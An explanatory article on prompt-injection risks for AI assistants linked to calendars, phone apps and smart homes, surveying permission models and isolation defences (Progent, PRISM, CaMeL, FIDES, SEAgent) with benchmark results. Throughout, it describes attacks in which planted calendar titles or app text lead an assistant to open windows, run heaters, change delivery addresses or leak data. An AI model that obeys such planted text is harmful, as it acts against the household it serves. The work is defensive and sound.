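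In April 2026, Google introduced a new version of Continued Conversation, an optional setting that keeps a smart speaker's microphone on for a few seconds after each answer. The new version works for everyone in the home, including guests. People often thank a speaker aloud, and with this setting on, the assistant may treat the thanks as the next turn, which was all the 2025 attacks needed. Google has since added defences against delayed triggering and says that the new version is better at ignoring speech not meant for the assistant. Even so, the second turn can now come from someone other than the person who asked the first question.

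### AppFunctions, App Intents and working the screen

An assistant can also operate a phone's apps in two more general ways. In the first, the app's developer offers it specific operations, called AppFunctions on Android. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini for cat pictures from Samsung's photo app. Gemini chooses the app's search function, the phone runs it, and the photos appear in Gemini. Each function has a description and takes particular types of data, such as a date or text.

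Apple's App Intents work similarly. Developers declare actions and the data each one takes, and Siri or the Shortcuts app can call those actions. Developers can also require the device to be unlocked for an action.

The second way is *screen automation*, in which the assistant reads an app's display and taps its buttons as a person would. Google offers it for apps without a suitable connection, and their developers don't have to write any code. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes it as a test feature for some Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones in the United States and Korea that works with selected food, grocery and ride apps. Gemini works in a "virtual phone environment" on the device, where the user can watch it, stop it or take over. It can keep working in the background after the user closes the chat.

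The difference matters most when the assistant follows planted instructions. Suppose a restaurant's description in a food app contains instructions to change the delivery address. If the app offers only functions for searching menus and filling a basket, the assistant can't change the address. With screen automation, it can tap the address on the screen and change it. Google lists a changed delivery address among the possible results of a prompt injection, along with unwanted orders and messages sent through an app's chat. It says Gemini aims to ask before making such changes and leaves some steps, such as entering a password, to the user.

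| Route | What the assistant can attempt | What the phone can restrict | What a record could contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Whatever the receiving app does with the address | Which addresses it opens | The address |
| AppFunctions | Operations that the developer offers | Which functions it calls, and the type of data | The function and the data |
| App Intents | Actions that the developer declares | The same, and whether the device must be unlocked | The action and the data |
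| Screen automation | Almost anything on the app's screen | Which apps it can open, and which steps the user must do | Taps and pictures of the screen |

The last column lists what each design makes it possible to record, though companies may record less. A function call is easier to check than a series of taps because it names the action, such as "change address", and software can compare that with the user's request. To check a tap in the lower half of a screen, the software must first work out what the tap is for.

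Typed operations don't solve the underlying problem, however. An event title is also typed, and the calendar attack worked because the type guarantees only that the title is text, not that the text is harmless. Types also don't control where an operation's results go next. Google suggests that users can find photos through an AppFunction and then text them to friends. The same sequence would be useful to an attacker who wanted the photos.

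Screen automation doesn't work on apps that Gemini can already connect to, including Google Home. This helps protect the home, because Gemini shouldn't be able to get round the ban on unlocking by opening the Home app and tapping the lock. Lock makers' own apps could be a gap if Google extends screen automation to more of them, since some, like Tedee's, unlock the door without asking for the voice PIN.

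Users can set screen automation to always run, ask every time or never run. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* says that Gemini can open only the apps the user allows, and that a notification the user can't dismiss shows when it is working. Google also plans to add a history to Android's privacy settings, showing which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. That would help a user who never asked for a ride notice that Gemini had opened the taxi app. It would help less if the user had asked for food, because the history would show that Gemini used the food app but not whether it sent the order to the right address or a stranger's.

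## How do connections and permissions set the size of the damage?

A planted invitation can open a window only if the same assistant reads the calendar and operates the home. People can therefore estimate how much harm an injection could do, without knowing how often injections succeed, by listing the places where strangers can write and the actions the assistant can take, then counting the pairs that planted text could connect. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe every attack in these terms, as an untrusted source joined to a "dangerous sink", such as a shell or a network connection, and credit the framing to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026).

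### Counting source-to-action pairs

An assistant might read four kinds of outside content (email, calendar, notifications and shared documents) and be able to take five actions (send email, change the calendar, open a link or app, operate a home device, and write to its memory). If all the content enters one context, text from any source can trigger any action, which gives 4 × 5 = 20 source-action pairs.

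AI agents commonly put trusted and untrusted data into the same context. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found this in OpenClaw and the three similar agents they examined, including one built with security as a main goal.

Disconnecting the home removes one action and the four pairs that end in it, leaving 16. Suppose the user wants to keep the home connected, and instead splits the assistant into two profiles with separate contexts and memories:

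- The first profile reads email and documents, and can send email and change the calendar. That makes 2 × 2 = 4 pairs.
- The second profile reads the calendar and notifications, and can open links or apps, operate the home and write to its own memory. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.

There are 10 direct pairs, but the first profile can also write to the calendar that the second one reads. An injected email could make the first profile create an event with instructions in its title, and the second profile could read the title and turn on a heater. Email and documents can each indirectly trigger three more actions this way, which adds 2 × 3 = 6 pairs and brings the total to 16. The split has removed only four pairs, because text in the calendar or a notification can no longer make the assistant send email or change the calendar.

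Moving just the calendar-editing tool to the second profile fixes most of this. The first profile then has 2 × 1 = 2 pairs and the second has 2 × 4 = 8, for a total of 10, and neither profile can write to anything the other reads. The user would also have to keep email alerts out of the second profile, since phone notifications often show the subject line of a new email.

The count treats direct and indirect pairs alike, although an indirect attack works only if two models in a row follow planted text. If each profile did so one time in ten, and the two results were independent, the attack through the calendar would work about one time in a hundred. The split therefore helps somewhat more than the count of 16 suggests.

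### Why the pairs need weights

Disconnecting the home and making the first split each leave 16 pairs. Disconnecting the home prevents any planted text from turning on the heater, but after the first split, text from all four sources can still turn it on.

A household can compare the possible damage by giving each action a weight. Suppose it gives a calendar change 1, a false memory 2, a sent email 3, an opened link or app 3, and control of a home device 5. These numbers are invented, and a household whose only smart device is a lamp would give home devices a lower weight.

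| Arrangement | Pairs | Pairs that end in the home | Weighted total | Most actions one source can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared context | 20 | 4 | 56 | 5 of 5 |
| Home disconnected | 16 | 0 | 36 | 4 of 5 |
| Two profiles, first split | 16 | 4 | 48 | 5 of 5 |
| Two profiles, calendar changes moved | 10 | 2 | 28 | 4 of 5 |

The last column takes the attacker's point of view. An attacker needs only one good way in, so a total can improve while the worst case stays the same, as it does with the first split. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, define blast radius in this spirit. They start from one compromised tool, follow every direct and indirect link to other tools, and divide the number of high-risk tools they reach by the number that exist:

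blast radius = high-risk tools reachable from the entry tool ÷ all high-risk tools

They then take the entry tool with the highest result. A tool is high-risk if its effects are hard to reverse or if it can send data out.

A percentage of tools still doesn't show which tool does the worst damage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, therefore recommends also asking what the most serious outcome is that an agent can cause before someone else has to make a decision. For the example assistant, that is probably a heater running in an empty house.

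### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules of thumb save some of the effort of counting. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could be used to send data out. An agent with all three can read a stranger's instructions, collect the user's secrets and send them to someone else. Removing any one of the three prevents this sequence.

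Willison addresses users as much as developers. Companies usually fix a reported leak by closing the channel the data left through, but they can't do this for people who combine tools from different makers. A single email tool may supply all three ingredients of a leak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It says that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

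- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because "changes state" covers deleting a file or switching on a device as well as sending data.

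Neither rule clearly covers physical harm. An assistant might read delivery notifications and operate a heater, but have no access to email or files and no way to send anything out. A planted notification could make it turn the heater on while nobody is home. No data leaves, so this is not the lethal trifecta. Willison's rule concerns only data theft, and a user who treated it as a general safety test would judge this assistant safe.

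Under the Rule of Two, the assistant clearly has A and C. Whether it also has B depends on whether a heater is a "sensitive system". If it is, the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. If the designer treats the heater as an ordinary smart plug, the assistant has only two, and the rule allows it to run unsupervised. Meta writes that an injection in an agent with only A and C will have "no meaningful impact", and its diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every combination of two properties "Safe". That is false for the heater, though the claim is much more reasonable for Meta's own example of this combination, an agent confined to a test environment.

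Counting any device that could injure someone or let in a burglar as a sensitive system would fix this, but almost every connected assistant would then have all three properties. A calendar is private, yet strangers can add to it, so reading it gives an assistant A and B, and any useful action adds C. The rule would require approval for nearly everything the assistant does, including scheduled jobs meant to run while the user is busy. Meta concedes that such background processes will be hard to fit into the rule.

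The rule also applies to one session at a time, but planted text can move from one session to another through a calendar or a memory. A designer who trusts the calendar because the user's own assistant wrote the events would wrongly leave out A in the second session. The trifecta is still a quick way to spot a likely data leak, and the Rule of Two is still a quick way to spot an agent that shouldn't run unsupervised. For an assistant connected to a home, the list of pairs is safer, because someone has to write down "notification to heater" and decide whether that is acceptable.

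### Least privilege for an assistant

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its current task requires. Conventional programs do the same few things every day, so an administrator can set their permissions once. But an assistant may need the calendar for one request and the thermostat for the next, so a fixed set of permissions that covers both gives it more access than either request requires.

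*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which someone can set limits. Take the request "Find the plumber's email and put the visit in my calendar":

| Level | What it limits | For this request |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model sees | Email search and event creation, with no home tools |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No event until the assistant has found the email |
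| Argument | The details of a call | One event, with no invited guests |
| Data | How much a tool returns | The plumber's message, not the whole inbox |
| Delegation | What a helper agent receives | The calendar agent gets no access to email |

With all five limits in place, an injection in the plumber's email could still put a wrong time in the calendar or add text to the event's title that the assistant reads in a later session, but it could not forward the inbox or turn on the boiler. Google does not let the Gemini app unlock doors, which is a limit at the first level, but it applies to every request, including the user's own.

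Read-only access is the simplest limit and suits many jobs, such as summarising the week's email. It protects against deletions and unwanted messages but not necessarily against leaks. Copilot couldn't send email, yet EchoLeak still got data out of it.

Narrow credentials matter as much as the choice of tools. A credential is what a program presents to a service to prove that it has access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub. An older type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools in every repository the user can open, and 16 of those tools can make changes. The assistant needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A newer type of token can limit it to reading that repository, and would have prevented a reported attack in which an injected instruction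 made an agent publish its user's private code.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use whatever an injection has reached, but they don't remove the injection. Text planted in a calendar can stay there for months and take effect when the assistant has a fresh credential.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, isolated the effect of a narrow credential. In most tests of defences, the model makes new choices in every run, so a difference in results may come from the model rather than the defence. Hagverdiyev let a model read planted instructions, saved the request it then made, and submitted that same request with a broad credential and with three versions of a narrow one. The 128 scenarios involved files, calendars, email and payments.

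The five models, all small enough to run on a local computer, chose actions outside the user's task 2,054 times. Under the broad credential, 1,649 of those actions went through. Under each narrow credential, none did. That result was nearly guaranteed, because Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful only if it fell outside the task's permissions, and the service refused exactly those actions. The 1,649 is more informative because it shows how rarely anything else stopped a fooled model. The service also never refused a permitted request in this part of the test. But Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task by hand, and somebody has to do that for every new request a real user makes.

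### Letting software write the permissions

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, hand that job to a second language model. In the version they revised in May 2026, the system works as follows:

1. A model reads the user's request, before any outside content arrives, and writes a policy. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and the details it may use, such as a particular recipient.
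2. Conventional software checks every tool call against the policy and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow.
3. As the agent learns more, the model may propose a new policy.
4. A program that solves logical formulas compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy only removes permissions, it takes effect at once. If it adds any, someone has to approve it.

In one example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the policy has to widen to allow more tools. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that account. One of the recent emails contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. The software blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. Even if the injection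 fools the model that writes the policy, allowing email would widen the policy and so would need approval.

Progent cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks as before on both benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most of the attacks even without Progent, the rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

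In these tests, Shi and colleagues had the system automatically approve every change that widened permissions, to imitate a careless user. The approval step, Progent's main guarantee, therefore did not contribute to the results. The results show that the policy-writing model rarely proposed anything that let an attack through. The first policy alone, written only from the user's request and never updated, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. However, AgentDojo is older than Progent, so its standard attacks don't target the policy-writing model, which a determined attacker would target.

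*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes two further limits of Progent. Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop an injection that makes the assistant lie to its user. Its guarantees also depend on its policies being correct and complete.

*PRISM*, from November 2026, decides by experiment which tools an agent may use. Luo and colleagues removed tools from an agent in a simulated environment and checked whether it could still finish its tasks. This separates the tools an agent needs from those it uses but can do without. One agent ran terminal commands in 31% of its attempts to report a failed software release, but when the researchers removed the terminal, it read the same logs from cloud storage and succeeded about as often.

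The researchers grouped tasks into roles, each with its own small set of tools. Across 325 tasks and 160 tools from three benchmarks, the average number of tools available fell from 45.7 to 9.9. Task success fell slightly, from 79.4% to 78.2%, while the blast radius fell from 100% to 15.9%. Progent's blast radius was 33.8% in the researchers' own comparison. They also ran 486 injection cases from AgentDojo, and the share in which the agent carried out at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. Most of the remaining failures came from tasks that needed permission to make changes.

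All four models in these tests date from 2024, but the blast radius depends mainly on which tools are available, so that figure should stay accurate for longer than the attack rates. The way Luo and colleagues trace indirect routes is a larger concern for connected assistants. Their method looks for matching data types and for exact text that passes from one tool to another. In a check of 200 cases, it missed seven links, all involving credentials that an agent had passed on in natural language. An injection whose wording changes between an email and a calendar event could go unnoticed in the same way.

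### Permissions that cost something and expire

Parkinson and colleagues proposed *elastic least privilege* in October 2026. The proposal includes a worked example, but nobody has tested it on real agents. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily get more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each grant of extra access expires and uses part of a budget that refills slowly. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use before choosing, so it has a reason to pick the weaker tool and return access early.

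Agents often choose more powerful tools than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to correct this with instructions and extra training. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) instead proposes hiding a risky tool from the agent until a trusted source has authorised its use.

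In the elastic design, the price depends on two things. The first is the power of the access: reading might cost 1 unit a minute, writing 3 and administering 9. The second is how close the session has come to a forbidden combination, which in the example is Meta's three properties together. If φ is the fraction of the combination already present, the price is multiplied by

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The value of s is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, and the system refuses. For an agent that has read public comments, which strangers can write, the rate for reading a public project's code is therefore 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. The rate for both reading and writing the code is (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because write access to a public project adds a second property.

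A session also keeps these properties until the system discards its whole context. If it has accessed private data, for example, it still counts as having done so after the access expires. In the simulated attack, an injected agent gained temporary access to eight private repositories, one a minute. The system blocked it from publishing something partway through, and blocked it again after all eight permissions had expired, because the private code could still have been in the context. This rule closes a gap like the one that delayed triggering exploited in Gemini.

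The same ceiling would severely restrict a personal assistant. Reading one inbox gives a session both untrusted input and private data, so it could not then send an email or switch on a lamp without special approval. Expiring permissions also help less in a home than on GitHub. If an assistant turns on a heater using 20-minute access, the heater stays on after the access expires. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits exposure, not harm, and recommend forbidding irreversible actions or asking about each one.

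### Two objections

Broad access makes an assistant useful. People connect one so that it can deal with requests they haven't thought of yet, and every limit will sometimes block something legitimate. One cyclist went back to Google Assistant because Gemini wouldn't open the garage door. Similarly, OpenAI warns that heavy restrictions in companies can push employees towards unsupervised tools.

There is also good evidence that many permissions can be removed with little loss. *PRISM* removed more than three-quarters of an agent's tools, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell by about one percentage point. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of cloud services, which found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. These findings are more convincing for repeated work, such as summarising email every Monday, than for unusual errands. Luo and colleagues expect the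 success rate to fall, and requests for extra access to rise, when many tasks are of a kind the system hasn't seen.

The other objection is that narrow permissions lead to more requests for approval, and users approve nearly all of them. Parkinson and colleagues report that one company found users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness, but a user who has clicked "yes" twenty times is unlikely to study the next prompt.

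One way to reduce hasty approvals is to ask less often. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of Progent's policy updates widened the assistant's permissions, and the software handled the rest on its own. When a person reviewed the first policy and each update that widened it, no attack succeeded, though a reviewer in a security experiment is probably more alert than someone using an assistant for everyday tasks. Parkinson and colleagues also propose grouping requests. In their simulation, the owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories during a job that should only summarise comments. That request is much harder to approve without thinking than 22 separate prompts. Leaving out the connection is still the best protection against hasty approval, because the assistant then has no way to take the action.

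### What users and administrators can set today

Most consumer assistants don't yet write a new policy for each request, so users have to limit the permanent connections themselves, starting with powerful actions they rarely use. In the weighted example, disconnecting the smart home removes 20 of the 56 points, more than disconnecting any single source. Some apps work with Gemini automatically, so it helps to check the list of connections.

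Gemini's home permission covers the whole account, so someone who wants voice control of two lamps could, in principle, use an account that has access only to those lamps. People who connect Claude's desktop app to a calendar can keep approval prompts on for any extension that runs commands, and users of Gemini's screen automation can set it to prompt them every time.

Other settings, such as the Google Calendar setting that adds invitations only from known senders, leave the number of pairs unchanged but reduce how many people can use them. A scheduled job that runs in a separate profile with one source and one action has only one pair, as long as nothing else reads what the job writes.

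Administrators have more precise controls. They can issue GitHub tokens that cover only named repositories and expire after an hour. They can also stop outsiders from seeing the details of new calendar events, through which data escaped in Miggo's test. OpenAI advises them to list every agent with its owner, purpose and access, and to require an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers. They should also practise stopping an agent and revoking its access as two separate steps, because a credential may still work elsewhere after a task ends.

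The inventory needs regular review because an update may give a read-only connection the ability to change data. OpenAI recommends blocking such additions until someone has examined them. In the example assistant, one new action would add four pairs.

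## Can an assistant be built so that what it reads cannot decide what it does?

Narrow permissions limit what a fooled model can do. Some researchers try to stop outside content from determining the assistant's actions at all. They assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, so they surround the model with ordinary code that controls which text may influence which tool call.

The request "Read today's events and warm the house before I get home" shows how their designs differ. An assistant needs two tools for it. It reads the calendar, finds that the last event ends at 18:00, and sets the heating to start at 17:45 so that the house is warm when the user arrives. Now suppose a stranger's invitation is also in the calendar. Its title could do harm in three ways:

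- It could tell the assistant to open a window, which the user never asked for.
- It could falsely state that the afternoon's meetings are off, so that the heating comes on at noon in an empty house.
- It could stay in the conversation and take effect at the user's next request.

Most of the designs deal well with the first. The false statement and the delayed instruction are harder.

### How AgentDojo scores a defence

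Many of the published results come from one test, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and an online bank. It includes 97 tasks for a user to request and 27 goals for an attacker, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting, which makes 629 cases. The workspace, for example, has 40 tasks and 6 attacker goals, which make 240 of those cases.

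The test gives three scores. The first is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. The second is the share of attack cases in which it still completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The third, the attack success rate, is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Conventional software calculates the scores by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

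AgentDojo has no smart home, so it can't show whether a defence would stop an attack on a heater. Its standard attacks also predate most of the defences. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that beats any particular attack, and they intended other researchers to add new attacks. A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a detector works, because an attacker can keep rewording the text until the detector misses it. It is better evidence for a design in which code blocks the action regardless of the text.

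### A separate context for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each app its own model, context and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, and its planning model chooses the apps. For the heating request, the hub would start the heating app, whose model would send the hub a request for the day's events. The hub would pass that request to the calendar app and return the answer. A conventional program in the hub carries the messages, checks their format and gets the user's permission for each exchange.

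If the planted title made the calendar app's model send a request to open a window, the request would not match the hub's plan, and the permission dialog would show the user a warning. This stops the attack from spreading to another app, provided the user refuses. The calendar app itself remains exposed, because Wu and colleagues did not address attacks within a single app. The false statement about the afternoon's meetings would also get through, because it would appear as a wrong time in an exchange that the user has good reason to allow.

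Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks using GPT-4, and 20.2% succeeded against a version without isolation. With isolation, a permission dialog appeared in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning. The outcome in those cases depended on what a user would click, so the 7.6% is not an attack success rate. The isolated system did as well as the non-isolated one on ordinary tasks, and it took less than 30% longer for about three-quarters of the requests.

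*ACE* (2025) later reported a weakness in the hub, whose own model receives each app's output in its prompt and then decides whether the task is complete. Gemini had a similar weakness in early 2025, when its agents kept their contexts private but all reported to one orchestrator. Ji and colleagues measured the effect by planting text in a database that supplied the hub with background information. Between 43% and 55% of those attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. When the same kind of text reached only an individual app's model, 3% to 6% succeeded.

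### Fixing the plan before reading anything

In a *plan-then-execute* design, a model writes the whole list of tool calls from the user's request alone, and conventional code then runs the list, so planted text can't change the plan. For the heating request, the list is to read today's events and set the heating. Nothing in the calendar can add a step that opens a window. Nor can it add one that deletes an event, so this design also protects the app that the text arrived in, which IsolateGPT does not. The assistant opens links or sends messages only if the user's request calls for it.

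However, the plan has to leave the heating time blank for the assistant to fill in from the calendar, so a fixed plan doesn't protect against the false statement.

The plan also covers only one request, so delayed triggering is still possible, as Brodt and colleagues point out. To prevent this, a designer also has to keep outside content away from the planning model in later turns.

### One model plans and another reads

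In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside content. A *quarantined* model reads outside content but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

CaMeL, from the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, turns this idea into a program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and a conventional interpreter runs it. A simplified plan for the heating request could look like this:

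```
events = read_events("today")
finish = ask_quarantined_model("When does the last event end?", events)
set_heating(start = finish - 15 minutes, temperature = 20)
```

At worst, the planted title makes the quarantined model return a wrong value for `finish`. It can't change the temperature, because the privileged model wrote that into the plan without reading the calendar. If the user had asked for "whatever temperature my guests prefer" and the guests' preferences were in an invitation, a stranger could change the temperature too.

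CaMeL can also restrict such values. Its interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the details of the call and these records. A household could have a policy that accepts heating times only from events the user created. The planted title would then have no effect on the heating, but a genuine invitation from the user's employer to a meeting that ends at 20:00 would have no effect either.

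The same difficulty is greater in the front-door case from Ji and colleagues, in which an attacker altered the message containing the daughter's ID. A policy that rejects IDs found in guests' messages would have kept out both the attacker and the daughter. Records of origin show who could have written a value, but that is often not enough to tell whether the value is right.

CaMeL has done well on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the approach to systems of several agents, reports that CaMeL is much more secure than simpler defences such as repeating the user's request after each tool call. It describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest and predicts that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues put the drop for CaMeL and similar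 designs at up to 30%.

Small models can struggle to write the plan. In a case study in *CapLite* (2026) that involved no attack, CaMeL called Qwen3-1.7B 30 times without running any tools. Granite-4.2-8B returned no code. The case study covers only one task, but it suggests a problem for assistants that run a small model on a phone or speaker to keep data private.

None of this stops planted text from reaching the user. *CapLite*, which proposes a separate defence for small models, describes another case in which an injection in a travel review contained only an instruction to add a sentence to the agent's answer. The injection affected the answer, although the agent changed nothing in any account. An assistant that reads its answers aloud could therefore pass on a stranger's advertisement.

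### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's privileged model can prepare branches for different situations, but it can't add a step after seeing what the calendar contains. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is less strict. Its planning model works one step at a time while conventional code tracks a label on every piece of data.

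Each label has two parts. The first is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the second is the set of people who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dee may read another, then

readers of a summary of both = {Ann, Ben, Cem} ∩ {Ben, Cem, Dee} = {Ben, Cem}

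Two rules use these labels. A tool call with real consequences may run only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule can stop a leak even when the first doesn't apply. For example, if an injection makes the assistant send Ann's private notes to Dee, the labels show that Dee isn't allowed to read them.

With these rules alone, reading the calendar would make everything that follows untrusted, and the assistant could not touch the heating. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model, which sees only a variable's name. Its version of the heating request could run as follows:

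1. The calendar tool returns the day's events. The planning model sees those the user created, but only a variable name in place of the stranger's title.
2. The planning model has a quarantined model check whether the user is coming home tonight. Code restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model reads the answer. If it is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the finishing time into another variable.
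4. The planning model sets the heating, using that variable for the time.

Step 3 relaxes the first rule slightly, since a stranger may have influenced the yes or no. Costa and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable exception because a single bit can't carry an instruction. The answer can still be wrong, as can the time in step 4. A designer can require trusted data for some details of a call and not for others. In their example, the recipient of a message must come from trusted data, but its text need not. A heating system could require a trusted temperature but accept an untrusted time, or it could require both to be trusted and not use the stranger's event.

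If the planning model reads the hidden title in full, its context is labelled untrusted, and the code then stops it from opening the window or setting the heating. That protection lasts into the next turn only if the assistant keeps the label with the conversation. The formal model behind FIDES also labels data that an agent saves. In practice, the calendar or notes app would have to store those labels, or text that the assistant copied there would appear trusted when it read it again.

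FIDES doesn't track what an observer can learn from whether a tool call happens. For example, a burglar who noticed that the heating had stayed off could guess that nobody was coming home.

On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent running on GPT-4o. With FIDES's hidden variables but no rules, 21 succeeded, and with the rules switched on, none did. The table shows the cost, as the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

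| Setting | No protection | Rules only | FIDES with rules | Tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% | 5% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 10% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 44% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 43% |

Over all 97 tasks, completion fell from about 82% to 52% with FIDES, and to 41% with the rules alone. The rules alone also stopped every attack, so the benefit of hiding text is that the agent completes more tasks. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o handling variables poorly. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Today's models probably lose even less.

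Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so the labels were certain to be correct. The perfect security score therefore shows that the code enforces labels that are already correct. A real household would first have to label its data correctly, including a shared calendar to which a colleague's assistant can add events.

### Rules about the path from one tool to another

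Ji and colleagues built SEAgent around the tools rather than the individual pieces of data. Each tool gets five attributes:

- what it acts on (local data, an external service or the physical world);
- whether it reads, writes or executes;
- how sensitive the operation is;
- whether its results come from a trusted source;
- whether its results are personal.

While the assistant works on a request, ordinary code builds a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result. Before a tool runs, the code checks the path leading to it against a list of rules. Depending on which rule matches, the code allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. These rules are *mandatory*, meaning that no agent can switch them off.

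One of the published rules blocks any path from an external tool with unfiltered results to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes. If the calendar tool counts as external and unfiltered, and the heating tool as moderately sensitive, this rule stops the planted title from opening a window. It also blocks the user's own request to warm the house, even when nothing has been planted. The household could change the rule to ask the user for approval instead of blocking. It could also label the calendar as trusted, but then the rule would no longer stop the planted title. Unlike FIDES, a label on a whole tool can't separate the user's events from a stranger's.

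The few false alarms in the tests show why it is tempting to relabel untrusted sources as trusted. SEAgent wrongly blocked two harmless tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues write that labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent this. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the change would let an attacker influence the agent through an article, which the rule was meant to prevent.

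SEAgent does more than the other designs to protect later turns. It clears the context and the graph after each request and keeps a separate store of past requests and tool results, each marked with its origin. When a new request needs something from the store, a model selects the relevant entries, and the code puts their origins back into the graph. A planted title that returns a day later therefore still counts as coming from the calendar, and the same rules apply. Because the graph includes messages between agents, SEAgent can also block a web-search agent that asks a lock agent to open a door.

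Ji and colleagues motivated the design with a test in a simulated smart home that has an owner and guests. Guests may leave messages, but only the owner may have the front door opened or grant somebody access. In each attack, text from a guest reached the assistant while it was working for the owner. The guest got the door opened in IsolateGPT and in a system that relied on training the model to resist injections. The attack on CaMeL with the altered ID was part of the same test. The same researchers built SEAgent, chose the attacks and set up the rival systems, so an independent replication would be valuable.

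They then tested SEAgent on two sets of benchmark attacks, and none succeeded. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 39.1% for an unprotected agent, 0.8% for IsolateGPT and 0% for SEAgent. A different benchmark, API-Bank, measured how often each system made the correct tool calls on harmless tasks:

| Tools needed | No protection | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | 54% | 75% |
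| Two | 79% | 37% | 71% |
| Three or more | 63% | 37% | 68% |

Ji and colleagues report that IsolateGPT lowers task success by up to 34%. That figure is the gap in percentage points between IsolateGPT and SEAgent on two-tool tasks; the gap with the unprotected agent is 42 points. Wu and colleagues had found no loss, but on a benchmark that Ji and colleagues consider too small and simple.

SEAgent's figures in the table come from runs without its memory store. In a second version of the test, with the store switched on, SEAgent got 50% of two-tool tasks right, compared with 74% for the unprotected agent. It did slightly better than the unprotected agent on one-tool tasks and clearly better on the longest ones. The part of the design that deals with delayed triggering may therefore make the agent worse at some tasks.

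### When the right action depends on what the assistant reads

All of these designs work best when the user's request determines what the assistant should do, but many useful requests don't. "Sort out whatever today's events need" could mean ordering a taxi, replying to a host or doing nothing, and the assistant can't know which until it has read the calendar.

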